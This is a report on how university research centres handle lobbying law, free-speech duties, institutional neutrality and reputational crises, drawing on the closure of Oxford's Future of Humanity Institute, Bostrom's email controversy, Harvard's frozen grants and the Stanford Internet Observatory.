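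How far the OfS can push universities is also unclear. In April 2026 a court overturned its £585,000 fine on the University of Sussex, partly because the regulator had misunderstood what counts as lawful speech. Bates Wells' *OfS revises freedom of speech guidance following Sussex v OfS* (2026) describes a remaining conflict between the OfS's position and charity law. Trustees must pursue their charity's aims and consider its reputation, yet the OfS treats both as likely irrelevant to decisions about speech. It accepts that trustees may have to balance these duties, but thinks reputation is very unlikely to outweigh academic freedom.

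These duties apply only in England. They protect researchers who speak for themselves, but they don't oblige a university to let a center campaign in its name or spend a grant on lobbying.

### Lobbying limits for American nonprofits

In the United States, private universities and most research nonprofits are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background* (2022) explains that the law bars these organizations from supporting or opposing any candidate for public office, however little it costs.

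Charities cannot endorse political candidates, but their employees can. In a 2007 ruling, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered the example of a hospital's chief executive who endorses a candidate in a newspaper advertisement. The candidate's campaign pays for the advertisement, which states that job titles are for identification only, and the hospital has not broken the ban. But if a university president endorses a candidate in the alumni newsletter, the university has broken it, even if the president calls the endorsement a personal opinion and pays for the space.

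American nonprofits can legally lobby within limits, and the American definition of lobbying is narrower than the British idea of political activity. It covers attempts to influence legislation, so asking a federal agency to tighten a safety regulation generally doesn't count. By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of a nonprofit's activities. The law firm Venable calls this test vague in *Lobbying* (2026). Lawyers often take it to mean less than about 5%, according to MultiState, a lobbying-services company.

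Most public charities can choose a clearer rule by filing a short form with the IRS. This is the 501(h) election, and it replaces the vague test with a spending limit. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the rates. For a nonprofit that spends $2 million a year on its charitable work, the limit is $250,000:

| Part of the budget | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
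| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

No more than a quarter of the $250,000 limit, or $62,500, can go to grass-roots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about specific legislation.

Suppose the nonprofit spends $100,000 meeting senators about a food-storage bill and another $100,000 on advertisements asking people to call their senators. Its $200,000 total is within the overall limit, but the advertisements exceed the grass-roots limit by $37,500. It owes a 25% tax on the excess, or $9,375. It could lose its tax exemption if it spent more than 150% of either limit over four years. With a steady budget, those thresholds would be $1.5 million in total or $375,000 on grass-roots lobbying.

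Much of what a research center does doesn't count toward lobbying limits. A full and fair analysis of a bill isn't lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion, as long as it doesn't directly urge readers to act. Testimony that a legislative committee requests in writing doesn't count either, nor does volunteers' time.

The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a nonprofit reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A university that spends $5 billion would have the same limit, 0.02% of its budget. The election is therefore much more useful to a small independent institute. If the university keeps the default test, a center shares one vague allowance with the medical school and the rest of the university. Its director should expect the university's government relations office to want a say before anyone lobbies.

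### Grants from private foundations

Some donors give through private foundations, which face separate IRS taxes on lobbying and have no allowance like the one above. A foundation that pays for lobbying owes 20% of the amount in tax, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe tax too.

A private foundation can still support a public charity that lobbies. It can give money for general use, provided it doesn't earmark any for lobbying. It can also fund a specific project up to the cost of its non-lobbying parts. If a food-storage project costs $500,000, including $100,000 for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

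Grants to organizations that don't qualify as public charities under American rules often ban any use of the money for lobbying. A British center with an American foundation grant should check for such a clause, because briefing members of Parliament on a bill might be legal in the UK and still breach the grant agreement.

### Institutional neutrality

A university may restrict its official statements more than the law requires. Under a policy of institutional neutrality, it takes no position on contested political questions that don't affect its own work. The best-known version is from 1967, when a University of Chicago committee chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven described a university as "the home and sponsor of critics" but "not itself the critic".

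The argument for neutrality is that an official view puts pressure on academics who disagree, especially those without permanent jobs. The policy binds only the people who speak for the university, because silencing individual academics would defeat its purpose. Alumni For Free Speech, a British campaign group, similarly argues in its *Report on Institutional Neutrality* (2026) that official positions risk creating an orthodox view on campus. English law doesn't require neutrality, but the Office for Students expects universities to defend their staff's right to speak "regardless of any institutional position".

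Neutrality can also protect a university from blame for what its members do. In a joint letter, AFFS (2026) gives the example of Bangor University in Wales. After a student society declined to host two speakers from Reform UK, the party accused Bangor of effectively banning it from campus. The university replied that societies' views were their own and that it remained politically neutral. That reply would have been less convincing from a university that often took sides.

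A skeptic could object that universities readily take positions when their own money is at stake, such as on research budgets or student visas. Universities also have to decide which questions affect their work, and a cautious administrator could use that discretion to keep an inconvenient center quiet.

The policy is hardest to apply to a center's director, who is both an academic and the head of a university unit. In 2020 Chicago's president, Robert Zimmer, said the principle covered departments and centers as well as the university's leaders. Under such a rule, a director can write a newspaper article calling for food stockpiles, but the center shouldn't call for them on its website. The simplest solution is for reports to name their authors and state that the views are theirs. A center that expects to make recommendations should ask its host to confirm in writing that this satisfies the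 policy.

### The dispute over FHI's biosecurity proposal

When FHI closed in 2024, a commenter in an online discussion sympathized with Oxford because they thought the line between scientific inquiry and activism had blurred at the institute. The commenter agreed with the conclusion of a paper proposing a UK biosecurity institute, but thought the paper didn't belong in a university. Another commenter replied that social scientists routinely recommend policies, many of them far more controversial.

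*Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security* (Nelson and Lewis, 2020), a three-page paper from the first year of Covid, recommended a body close to government that would deal with natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats. The institute would work against biological weapons, develop defenses such as better diagnostics, promote responsible biotechnology and train specialists. Nelson and Lewis recommended a policy without supporting a party or asking anyone to vote for a bill.

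Other academics have made very similar proposals. CSER's *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* also called for a body to coordinate British work on biological security. In *Three lines of defence*, Ord proposed a new government structure for managing extreme risks and signed the evidence as an Oxford researcher. When a parliamentary committee examined biosecurity in 2019, Nelson, O'Brien and colleagues sent joint evidence from FHI, Oxford's Mathematical Ecology Research Group and several outside organizations.

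Universities also get credit for this work. The REF counts effects on public policy as impact, and universities submitted more than 6,000 impact case studies in 2021, according to UKRI (2023). In its philosophy submission that year, the University of Oxford credited Allan Dafoe of FHI with informing a parliamentary group's recommendations on international AI policy. Oxford also listed an FHI report proposing that AI companies share any enormous future profits. An earlier case study, REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, claimed "considerable impact on policy" for Bostrom's work. A faculty that submits such claims can't easily argue that policy proposals have no place in a university.

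The critic has a better case about the paper's quality. Nelson and Lewis didn't estimate what the institute would cost or examine whether an existing body could do the job. They gave no source for their claim that an engineered pathogen could infect and later kill hundreds of millions of people before anyone detected it. A busy official may read only three pages during a pandemic, but a university center should normally base those pages on a longer study. If most of FHI's output had been like this, the philosophy faculty could reasonably have asked why it was hosting FHI.

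There is no public evidence that this paper damaged FHI's relations with Oxford, and the second commenter doubted that this kind of work would have worried the university. Under current free-speech duties, an English university would find it hard to justify stopping such a paper because of its conclusion. It could still judge the paper weak when deciding on a promotion.

### Signing a statement on superintelligence

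The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* helps show where these lines fall in practice. Its single sentence declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it doesn't call for any particular law.

The statement that the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025 goes further. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor in Toronto. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan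 Rice, who advised Barack Obama, among the first signatories.

An academic at an English or American university can normally sign either statement. A job title beside the name identifies the signatory without committing the university, though it helps if the organizers say so. A center shouldn't sign as a center without its host's permission, because readers will reasonably take its signature as the university's. A neutrality policy would almost certainly prevent the university itself from signing, and an argument that a ban serves its educational purposes would be strained.

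An independent charity in England can sign both the 2023 and 2025 statements if its trustees decide that doing so furthers its purposes. The 2023 statement is closer to raising awareness, while the 2025 one is political activity because it seeks a change in law or policy. An American nonprofit that has made the 501(h) election probably isn't lobbying when it signs the 2025 statement, which names no bill. If it then asks its supporters by email to tell Congress to pass a bill containing the statement's ban, the cost of the email counts toward its grass-roots limit. The charity couldn't tell people in either country to vote for a candidate because that candidate had signed.

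## Managing reputational damage between center and host

Even when researchers speak only for themselves, headlines usually name their university. One person's words can embarrass thousands of colleagues who have never heard of the center. The host can also harm the center, because a government in a dispute with a university can stop the work of research groups that had no part in it.

### Nick Bostrom's 1996 email

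In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, posted in a thread about offensive ways of communicating on the Extropians mailing list, a forum on future technologies. He wrote that he liked repugnant statements if they were correct, and gave as an example the claim that black people are "more stupid than whites", which he said he thought was true. He added that he didn't dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear.

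Émile Torres, a former supporter of Bostrom's ideas about the far future who had become a prominent critic, found the email about 26 years after Bostrom sent it. Bostrom learned that it was about to come out and published it himself, with an apology. In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, he called the message "disgusting" and said he had first apologized for it within 24 hours of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive ability. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area of expertise, and that he would leave that debate to others. He then discussed what "eugenics" means and which kinds of genetic screening he might support.

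Many of the objections were to the apology itself. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that Bostrom had not explicitly apologized for the claim about IQ. An anonymous forum post from March 2023, *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, called the tone glib and the passage on eugenics irrelevant, and complained that he had left the slur uncensored and seemed open to discredited race science. According to the post, any colleague or press officer would have caught these problems. CSER's acting director was "profoundly disappointed" that Bostrom had not clearly disavowed race science. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared a building with FHI, condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words".

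Bostrom also had defenders. *I support Bostrom* argued that there was little value in judging him by an email he had sent as a student and no longer endorsed. Some commenters on the anonymous post thought it was misleading to say he had "reused" a slur when he was quoting it to repudiate it. Another commenter, Habryka, argued that FHI was valuable because it explored ideas that other places avoided, and that closing it would be better than giving it to a safer director who lacked Bostrom's vision.

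These arguments answer the charge that Bostrom was a racist better than the charge that he had been a careless director. He knew that the email would become public and that FHI's relations with Oxford were already poor. A former FHI employee wrote that, whatever the apology said, the obvious failure to have it vetted was disqualifying in someone with such a prominent position.

### Seven months without a director

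Oxford told The Daily Beast that it was investigating but condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views in the email. Nobody disputed who had written it, so the university could condemn the words before the inquiry ended. But the statement gave staff and journalists an idea of what Oxford thought before it had reached a finding about the writer.

The university suspended Bostrom during the inquiry and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work. Employers often ban contact to stop a suspect from pressuring witnesses. Bostrom sent the email nine years before FHI was founded, so few of his colleagues could have witnessed it, though some may have had complaints about the apology.

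The rule left the institute without anyone to represent it. FHI's staff asked what would happen to them, but Ough reports that the university refused to speak to them because this was a matter for the director. A former colleague described Bostrom as a stickler for rules, so he was unlikely to advise them informally. The faculty had sometimes relaxed its hiring freeze after negotiation, but presumably nobody at FHI now had the standing to negotiate.

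Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher in FHI's biosecurity group, resigned, citing the director's "careless attitude" toward social justice and "basic human decency". Others waited for the finding, which came seven months after the apology. That is almost 30% of a two-year contract.

On 10 August 2023 Oxford wrote to Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that his apology was sincere. He published an extract from the letter below the apology and went back to work. The extract doesn't discuss whether he had handled the affair well as a director. Oxford later told him that the email had nothing to do with its decision to close FHI.

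Other British academics have had different outcomes. In 2019 a Cambridge college dismissed Noah Carl, a junior research fellow, after investigating his work on race and intelligence. Carl's case concerned recent research, whereas Bostrom's email was decades old and he had rejected it. In July 2022 Goldsmiths, a London college, suspended two academics over an email to students. An independent investigation found "no case to answer", and the college reinstated them. Goldsmiths' *Apology to Professor Des Freedman and Dr Gholam Khiabany* (2023) came out 17 months after the suspension, along with a summary of the investigation. A host that suspends people too quickly can therefore end up with a second embarrassment.

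### Press coverage of Musk and effective altruism

The email surfaced two months after the collapse of FTX, which had already hurt the reputation of effective altruism and groups close to it. Because FHI shared donors and staff with the movement, journalists could reasonably treat them as one group. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford had rarely shown much pride in the movement, though it had started there.

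Elon Musk's connection with FHI was weaker, but it got into the headlines. He praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and then became a donor. Researchers at FHI received $1.8 million in 2015 from a Future of Life Institute program that Musk largely paid for. This was less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave later. When FHI closed, the Guardian's headline called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", and the local paper ran *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* listed Musk first among the funders, ahead of the European Research Council, and didn't name Open Philanthropy.

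None of the coverage was false. Editors had an obvious reason to name Musk rather than Open Philanthropy, because he is famous and it isn't. His name was also much less controversial in 2015, so more careful vetting then would not have prevented the problem. The Observer went further and put "eugenics on steroids" in the headline of its article on FHI's legacy. Bostrom's digression on eugenics had made that association easier to draw.

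A center can publish its income by donor every year, which gives the host's press office accurate figures to send reporters. Reporters on deadline may then describe a small donor as small, though the center can't control the headlines. The center should also avoid using a celebrity donor in its publicity unless it would be content to be associated with that person ten years later.

### Harvard's frozen grants

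In April 2025 the Trump administration accused Harvard of tolerating antisemitism and demanded changes to its governance, hiring and admissions. Harvard refused on 14 April. Within hours the government froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts.

Sarah Fortune, an immunologist at Harvard's school of public health, received an order the next day to stop work on tuberculosis. She led a consortium of universities with a federal contract worth about $60 million. Her research had nothing to do with campus protests or admissions. Open Philanthropy gave about $500,000, less than 1% of the contract's value, so that partners in Pittsburgh could finish one vaccine study in monkeys.

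Harvard promised $250 million of its own money that May to support researchers who had lost grants. In September a federal judge ruled that the freeze was unlawful, and the government appealed. A center with a two-year grant could easily have lost its staff while waiting for the ruling.

Most existential-risk centers rely on private donors, so a freeze on federal grants would hurt them less. They are more vulnerable to losing students and researchers. In May 2025 the federal government also tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, who made up about 6,800 of its students, or 27%. A judge blocked the order, but it still gave foreign doctoral students good reason that summer to choose a university outside the US, such as Toronto, over Harvard.

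### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which opened in 2019 to study abuse of social media, was itself the target, whereas at Harvard the government's quarrel was with the university. In 2020 the observatory helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, whose analysts, mostly undergraduates, tracked rumors about voting and sometimes alerted a social media company when a post seemed to break its rules. The companies took no action about two-thirds of the time, according to Renée DiResta, the observatory's research manager, in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026).

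Critics called this a scheme to censor conservatives for the government. Conservative groups sued three times, and a congressional committee led by the Republican Jim Jordan subpoenaed documents. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported in June 2024 that the committee had also published students' names. By then the founding director had left, Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, and others on the eight-person team were looking for new jobs on the university's advice.

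Stanford denied that it had closed the Stanford Internet Observatory under pressure. A statement said that the observatory's founding grants were running out and that it was looking for new money. Work on child safety, a journal and an annual conference would continue under Professor Jeff Hancock, as would some research on misinformation around the 2024 election. Platformer's sources said the lab itself would do no more research on elections.

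DiResta blames the closure of the Stanford Internet Observatory on a combination of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. She is grateful that Stanford spent millions on the legal defense, but says the university would not publicly correct false claims. The observatory's opponents also attributed the closure to politics. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!" The journalist Matt Taibbi, who had accused the observatory of helping censors, called the closure a seeming win in *A Rare Win for Free Speech?* (2024), but wondered whether it was illusory.

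Both sides had reasons to exaggerate the campaign's effect, and the grants were in fact ending, but lack of money can't be the whole explanation. If each of the eight staff cost $200,000, the team cost $1.6 million a year, and Stanford was already spending millions on lawyers. Universities usually expect centers to raise their own funds, so Stanford could let this one shrink without announcing a decision to give in.

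The courts ruled too late to help the team. On 1 July 2026 a federal judge dismissed one of the suits, *Hines v. Stamos*, three years after it began and two years after the team broke up. An appeals court agreed on 24 November. According to DiResta's *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), it found no communication between the partnership and Facebook about Jill Hines, the plaintiff who had appealed. The rulings were based on jurisdiction and on whether anyone could trace the plaintiffs' injuries to the researchers, so they don't settle whether a university group should flag posts to companies. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that the suit had already succeeded in silencing research.

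### Would independence have protected it better?

Independence would not have kept the observatory out of court. The plaintiffs in *Hines v. Stamos* also sued Graphika, a private company, and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticized it. A judge dismissed that case in 2024, writing that it was about punishing the nonprofit for its speech, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. The nonprofit could respond publicly throughout, which DiResta felt unable to do at Stanford.

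Media Matters, another nonprofit that X sued, laid off at least a dozen people in May 2024 while fighting several legal battles. A small institute without rich donors might not have survived one of them.

Researchers at the University of Washington were Stanford's partners in the same election project and faced the same lawsuit, but they went on to study rumors during the 2024 election. A university can therefore protect a contested center if its leaders want the work to continue. Stanford gave its researchers excellent legal protection but did much less to protect their jobs. For a center that expects lawsuits, a committed university is probably the safest home, followed by a nonprofit with a large legal reserve. A university that will pay for lawyers but not for further research may be worse than either.

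Researchers can also face pressure that no employer can prevent. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a judge temporarily blocked a State Department policy in 2026. The judge thought a research coalition was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation.

### Precautions to agree before a crisis

A center should agree with its host on an inquiry process before anyone is under suspicion, and it can use FHI's experience to decide what to ask for at each stage.

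| Stage | What happened at Oxford | What to agree beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | The university condemned the email's views while still investigating | One person answers the press, and the first statement avoids judging the accused |
| Suspension | Bostrom could not contact colleagues or work for FHI | A deputy takes over the same day, and the no-contact rule covers only matters under investigation |
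| Inquiry | The university would not talk to FHI's staff | A named official updates staff every two weeks, and the inquiry has a deadline |
| Finding | Bostrom published an extract from the university's letter | The host publishes a summary as prominently as its first statement |

The deputy matters most, and needs the host's written confirmation that they can approve spending, negotiate contracts and speak for the center whenever the director is suspended, ill or away. Having respected senior researchers is not enough, since FHI had several. During the dispute over Bostrom, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a co-director for FHI, which would have served the same purpose. Some founders will dislike sharing power, but without such a deputy, one complaint can leave the center with no one to represent it.

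Legal cover should include students, visitors and people on short contracts, and continue after they leave. DiResta's job ended two years before the court dismissed the case against her. The center should ask whether the host will pay for a lawyer when a committee subpoenas an individual, and whether it will extend contracts that expire during a lawsuit. Independent groups need to buy insurance early. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several small nonprofits that had criticized it, and the founder of one, the Midas Project, said insurers then refused to cover the group.

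A center should also have several people who are used to speaking in public about its work. FHI did fairly well at this, since Anders Sandberg was often in the British media and Toby Ord had written a popular book. But Bostrom doesn't use Twitter, so Sandberg posted the apology there for him, which tied a second well-known researcher to a statement he hadn't written. A director facing a personal scandal should have someone outside the center read the draft statement, publish it through a personal channel, and leave the other spokespeople free to talk about the research.

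## How the Future of Humanity Institute lost its host

When the row over Bostrom's email began in January 2023, FHI had been under a hiring freeze for more than two years and had lost its largest team and many of its junior researchers. People still disagree about why Oxford let a famous, well-funded institute shrink and then closed it.

The Faculty of Philosophy has never published its side, and most of the witnesses are former FHI staff. The fullest account is Ough's book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), which expands his magazine article. According to a disclosure in the article, the magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough.

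### From three researchers to forty staff and back

According to Sandberg, FHI developed for a long time "inside and alongside" the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a slightly older Oxford center. The two shared a building until 2021. FHI stayed small until Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attracted donors, and then it grew quickly.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2005 | FHI opens with three years of funding, and soon has three salaried researchers besides Bostrom |
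| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives £1.6 million, and the AI governance program starts |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy awards £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history |
| 2019 to early 2020 | FHI peaks at about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors |
| April 2020 | Oxford freezes much of its recruitment because of Covid |
| Late 2020 | FHI can no longer hire or raise funds freely |
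| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves Oxford, and Owen Cotton-Barratt resigns in August |
| June 2022 | Tanya Singh leaves, with the headcount back at its 2017 level |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

The freeze did so much damage because most staff had short contracts. Suppose an institute has 40 people on contracts averaging two and a half years and extends 30% of them, as FHI did. Each year 28% of the staff leave, so if it can't hire anyone, it has 29 people after one year, 21 after two and 15 after three. FHI won occasional exceptions to the freeze, which slowed the decline, but it also lost the whole governance team at once. In his personal essay *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg admits that the policy of short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

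FHI's closure was badly organized. The faculty had announced in late 2023 that it would not renew contracts, but Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker asked him to return his work computer.

### Why a record grant went unspent

Sandberg does not say how much of the £13.3 million went unspent because of the faculty's slow hiring and later freezes. According to the funder's record, some of the money may never have reached Oxford.

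Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years from July 2018. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 of this by the page's last recorded update, in January 2021. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is roughly £9.4 million, or 70% of the maximum. The rest was "conditional on successful hiring". A center that can't hire therefore can't spend the money it has or qualify for the remainder.

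The award would have been hard to spend even with a helpful faculty. Most of it was for people, including biosecurity researchers, the AI governance team and the Research Scholars Programme. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* also mentions full funding for up to eight graduate students. Spread evenly, the maximum award came to about £4.5 million a year. If each person cost £80,000 a year including overhead, that would have paid for 56 people, more than FHI ever employed.

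The dates also suggest that the freeze was only part of the problem. By late 2020, more than three-quarters of the three-year award period had passed. Unless the award came with a long extension, much of the underspending must have built up while FHI could still hire. Slow processing by the faculty or an overambitious plan could explain this.

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records another $939,263 for doctoral students in February 2020. Three months later, Open Philanthropy recommended a further £1.3 million to hire research scholars. The institute was therefore raising money for more junior posts, with a large grant still unspent, just before the faculty stopped it from doing so. Funders often see unspent money as a reason to wait, but here it should also have prompted someone to ask the faculty how many people it could process in a year.

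### Covid and FHI's own freeze

In 2020, Oxford's vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, announced a university-wide recruitment freeze to staff for an initial 12 months, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. The freeze doesn't explain why FHI couldn't hire researchers.

Oxford University's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) took effect on 21 April 2020. It exempted research posts in grades 1 to 10 that were fully funded by external grants, which would have included most of FHI's researchers. Other departments used the exemption. That month, the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences' *Recruitment Process during COVID-19* (2020) set out how to keep recruiting to such posts.

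For administrative staff, the protocol's summary table required central approval to create a post, extend a fixed-term contract or advertise outside the university, even when external money paid the salary. External funding was one possible ground for approval, but the department also had to make a strong case that existing staff couldn't absorb the work. FHI was short of administrators, so the Covid rules probably made its hiring problems worse without directly stopping it from hiring researchers.

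Ough dates the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI's) freeze to late 2020, months after the university's. It covered new staff, research scholars and fundraising, though the Covid protocol did not ban fundraising. Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university, while Sandberg and FHI's closing statement blame the faculty. The difference matters because an institute can appeal to the university against a faculty decision, but has no obvious route of appeal if the university made the decision.

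The fundraising freeze also had exceptions, or at least some awards were already in progress when it began. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.1 million over two years for FHI's early-career programs, to be paid through Oxford. A later grant of $400,000 for administration went through the charity Effective Ventures instead. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates it to November 2021. So money for administrators was available, at least outside the university, a year after the freeze began.

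### What Oxford has said

Oxford explained the closure publicly in a three-sentence statement. It said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", that after considering this it had decided to close FHI, and that it recognized the institute's contribution to a field that other Oxford researchers would probably continue to study. Oxford gave the statement to the Oxford Times in 2024 and later sent Ough the same text in reply to a detailed list of questions.

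Bostrom says Oxford gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. The university has not contradicted him. In its public statement, Oxford neither accused FHI of misconduct nor criticized its research, but universities rarely do either when they close an institute.

### Faculty obstruction

Every former FHI staff member Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to stifle the institute's work. Several thought relations had worsened after Timpson became chair. Bostrom recalls new rules and procedures in 2019 and 2020 that seemed designed "to throw sand into the gears". In the forum discussion of Sandberg's report, Carrick Flynn, the former administrator, wrote that FHI died "because Oxford killed it".

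The order of events is consistent with Timpson being hostile to FHI, but also with Timpson inheriting an institute that was becoming unmanageable. Timpson arrived in 2018, and the new rules and then the freeze followed. That same year, FHI received its record grant and started both its Research Scholars Programme and its doctoral scholarships, so any new chair would have faced far more FHI paperwork than the previous one.

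The fundraising freeze looks like the best evidence that the faculty was hostile, since faculties seldom turn money away. But a forum commenter argued that the freeze was unusual rather than fatal, because FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. That figure is probably too high, since Open Philanthropy had committed only about £9.4 million of the 2018 award and FHI had spent some of it. Still, a faculty could reasonably tell an institute to spend its existing grants before seeking new ones, though this is harder to defend when the faculty also stops the institute from hiring the people those grants were for.

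### Neglect of the relationship

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years as an FHI manager, thinks Bostrom's handling of the relationship was probably the biggest single cause of the closure. He calls that handling "garden variety incompetence". He writes that both sides contributed to the breakdown in his time, and that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He believes he partly repaired relations with the faculty and the Oxford Martin School, at least temporarily.

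His testimony is valuable because he criticizes his own side and dates the trouble to years before Timpson. But he had moved to CSER long before the freeze, so he can't say what finally led the faculty to impose it.

The offenses Ough lists are small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and traveled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly charges. None of this would justify closing an institute, but it would make a tired administrator less willing to do FHI a favor, and FHI needed many favors because its hires and grants were unusual.

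Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter of August 2021 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the later years. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. He sent the letter to Bostrom, FHI's staff and some allies, and someone else passed it to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but set FHI back administratively by about a year.

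The freeze began months before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it. But the letter may have made the freeze harder to lift, because the faculty now had a senior insider's statement that the director neglected management.

### Growth beyond the faculty's capacity

Sandberg's favorite image for Oxford is a coral reef, full of small holes where odd fish can hide. He writes that FHI "grew too big for its hole". Ough says FHI outgrew the body that housed it, though he gives no numbers for the faculty. This explanation is close to the official reason and explains the freeze well. FHI had grown from a handful of people to about 40, but it still depended on an office built for philosophers.

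FHI's growth does not fully explain its closure. By June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 size, and it kept losing people. If the faculty could manage the institute in 2017, it should have been able to manage a smaller one in 2023. One possible answer is that FHI had also lost its own operations staff by then, so each remaining researcher may have needed more of the faculty's time. Another is that the faculty didn't want to go back to the old arrangement.

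Ough reports that within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. His assumption that the lab was meant to replace FHI is a guess, but the faculty clearly had room for some new work on AI. A shortage of capacity is usually a shortage for a particular purpose, and somebody had to decide that FHI was not worth the effort.

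### Unease about the research

An academic from another Oxford department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. Some insiders had doubts too. Carla Zoe Cremer, the former FHI research scholar who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, thought much of its work was low quality and perhaps harmful. In her view, FHI treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers when it should have studied the institutions that produce them all. Bostrom complained of a growing "pressure to conform".

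Disapproval of FHI's subject can't have been decisive on its own. The same faculty kept the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), whose philosophers also worked on the far future, and in 2021 the university submitted FHI's influence on AI policy to the Research Excellence Framework as a success of Oxford philosophy. The faculty may have objected more to FHI's style than to its topics. GPI wrote papers that philosophers could recognize as philosophy, while FHI hired large numbers of young people to explore whatever seemed important. Low regard for FHI's work probably mattered most when FHI wanted an exception to a rule, since people are more willing to make exceptions for work they admire.

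### The email affair

The controversy over Bostrom's email came more than two years after the freeze, so it can't have started the decline. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 also came too late to have done so. Either could have influenced the decision of late 2023, a few months after Bostrom returned from suspension. Oxford told him that the email played no part in the decision. The university had just cleared him, so it would have had legal reasons to say this even if it were untrue, but there is no evidence that it was.

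At an informal wake in a pub, Toby Ord told his colleagues that FHI's closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. But the dates suggest that the causes built on each other. Poor relations made rapid growth harder to absorb, which makes the 2020 freeze fairly easy to understand. The freeze then removed the people and projects that gave Oxford a reason to keep the institute. The former staff can't explain, and the faculty hasn't explained, why three years of negotiation didn't produce a smaller FHI that both sides could accept.

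### The failed rescues

FHI's senior staff considered at least five ways out, and Ough's account gives few dates for them.

FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. Open Philanthropy had an obvious interest in whether FHI could use its money, but the request bypassed the people who processed FHI's contracts. A joint proposal with the faculty, in which Open Philanthropy offered to pay for the staff that an independent unit would need, might have worked better.

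FHI could have appointed a chief executive to take over management while Bostrom kept control of research. This would have directly addressed Cotton-Barratt's complaint and given the faculty someone else to deal with. Nobody has said publicly why it didn't happen. An outside appointment would have needed an exception to the hiring freeze, so FHI should have made the change while it could still recruit.

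A college could have employed FHI's staff and kept the institute in Oxford. Most Oxford colleges are legally separate from the university and employ their own staff, and the Covid freeze didn't apply to them. But the college would have had to take on an institute with unusual contracts and a strained relationship with a faculty whose members teach in the colleges.

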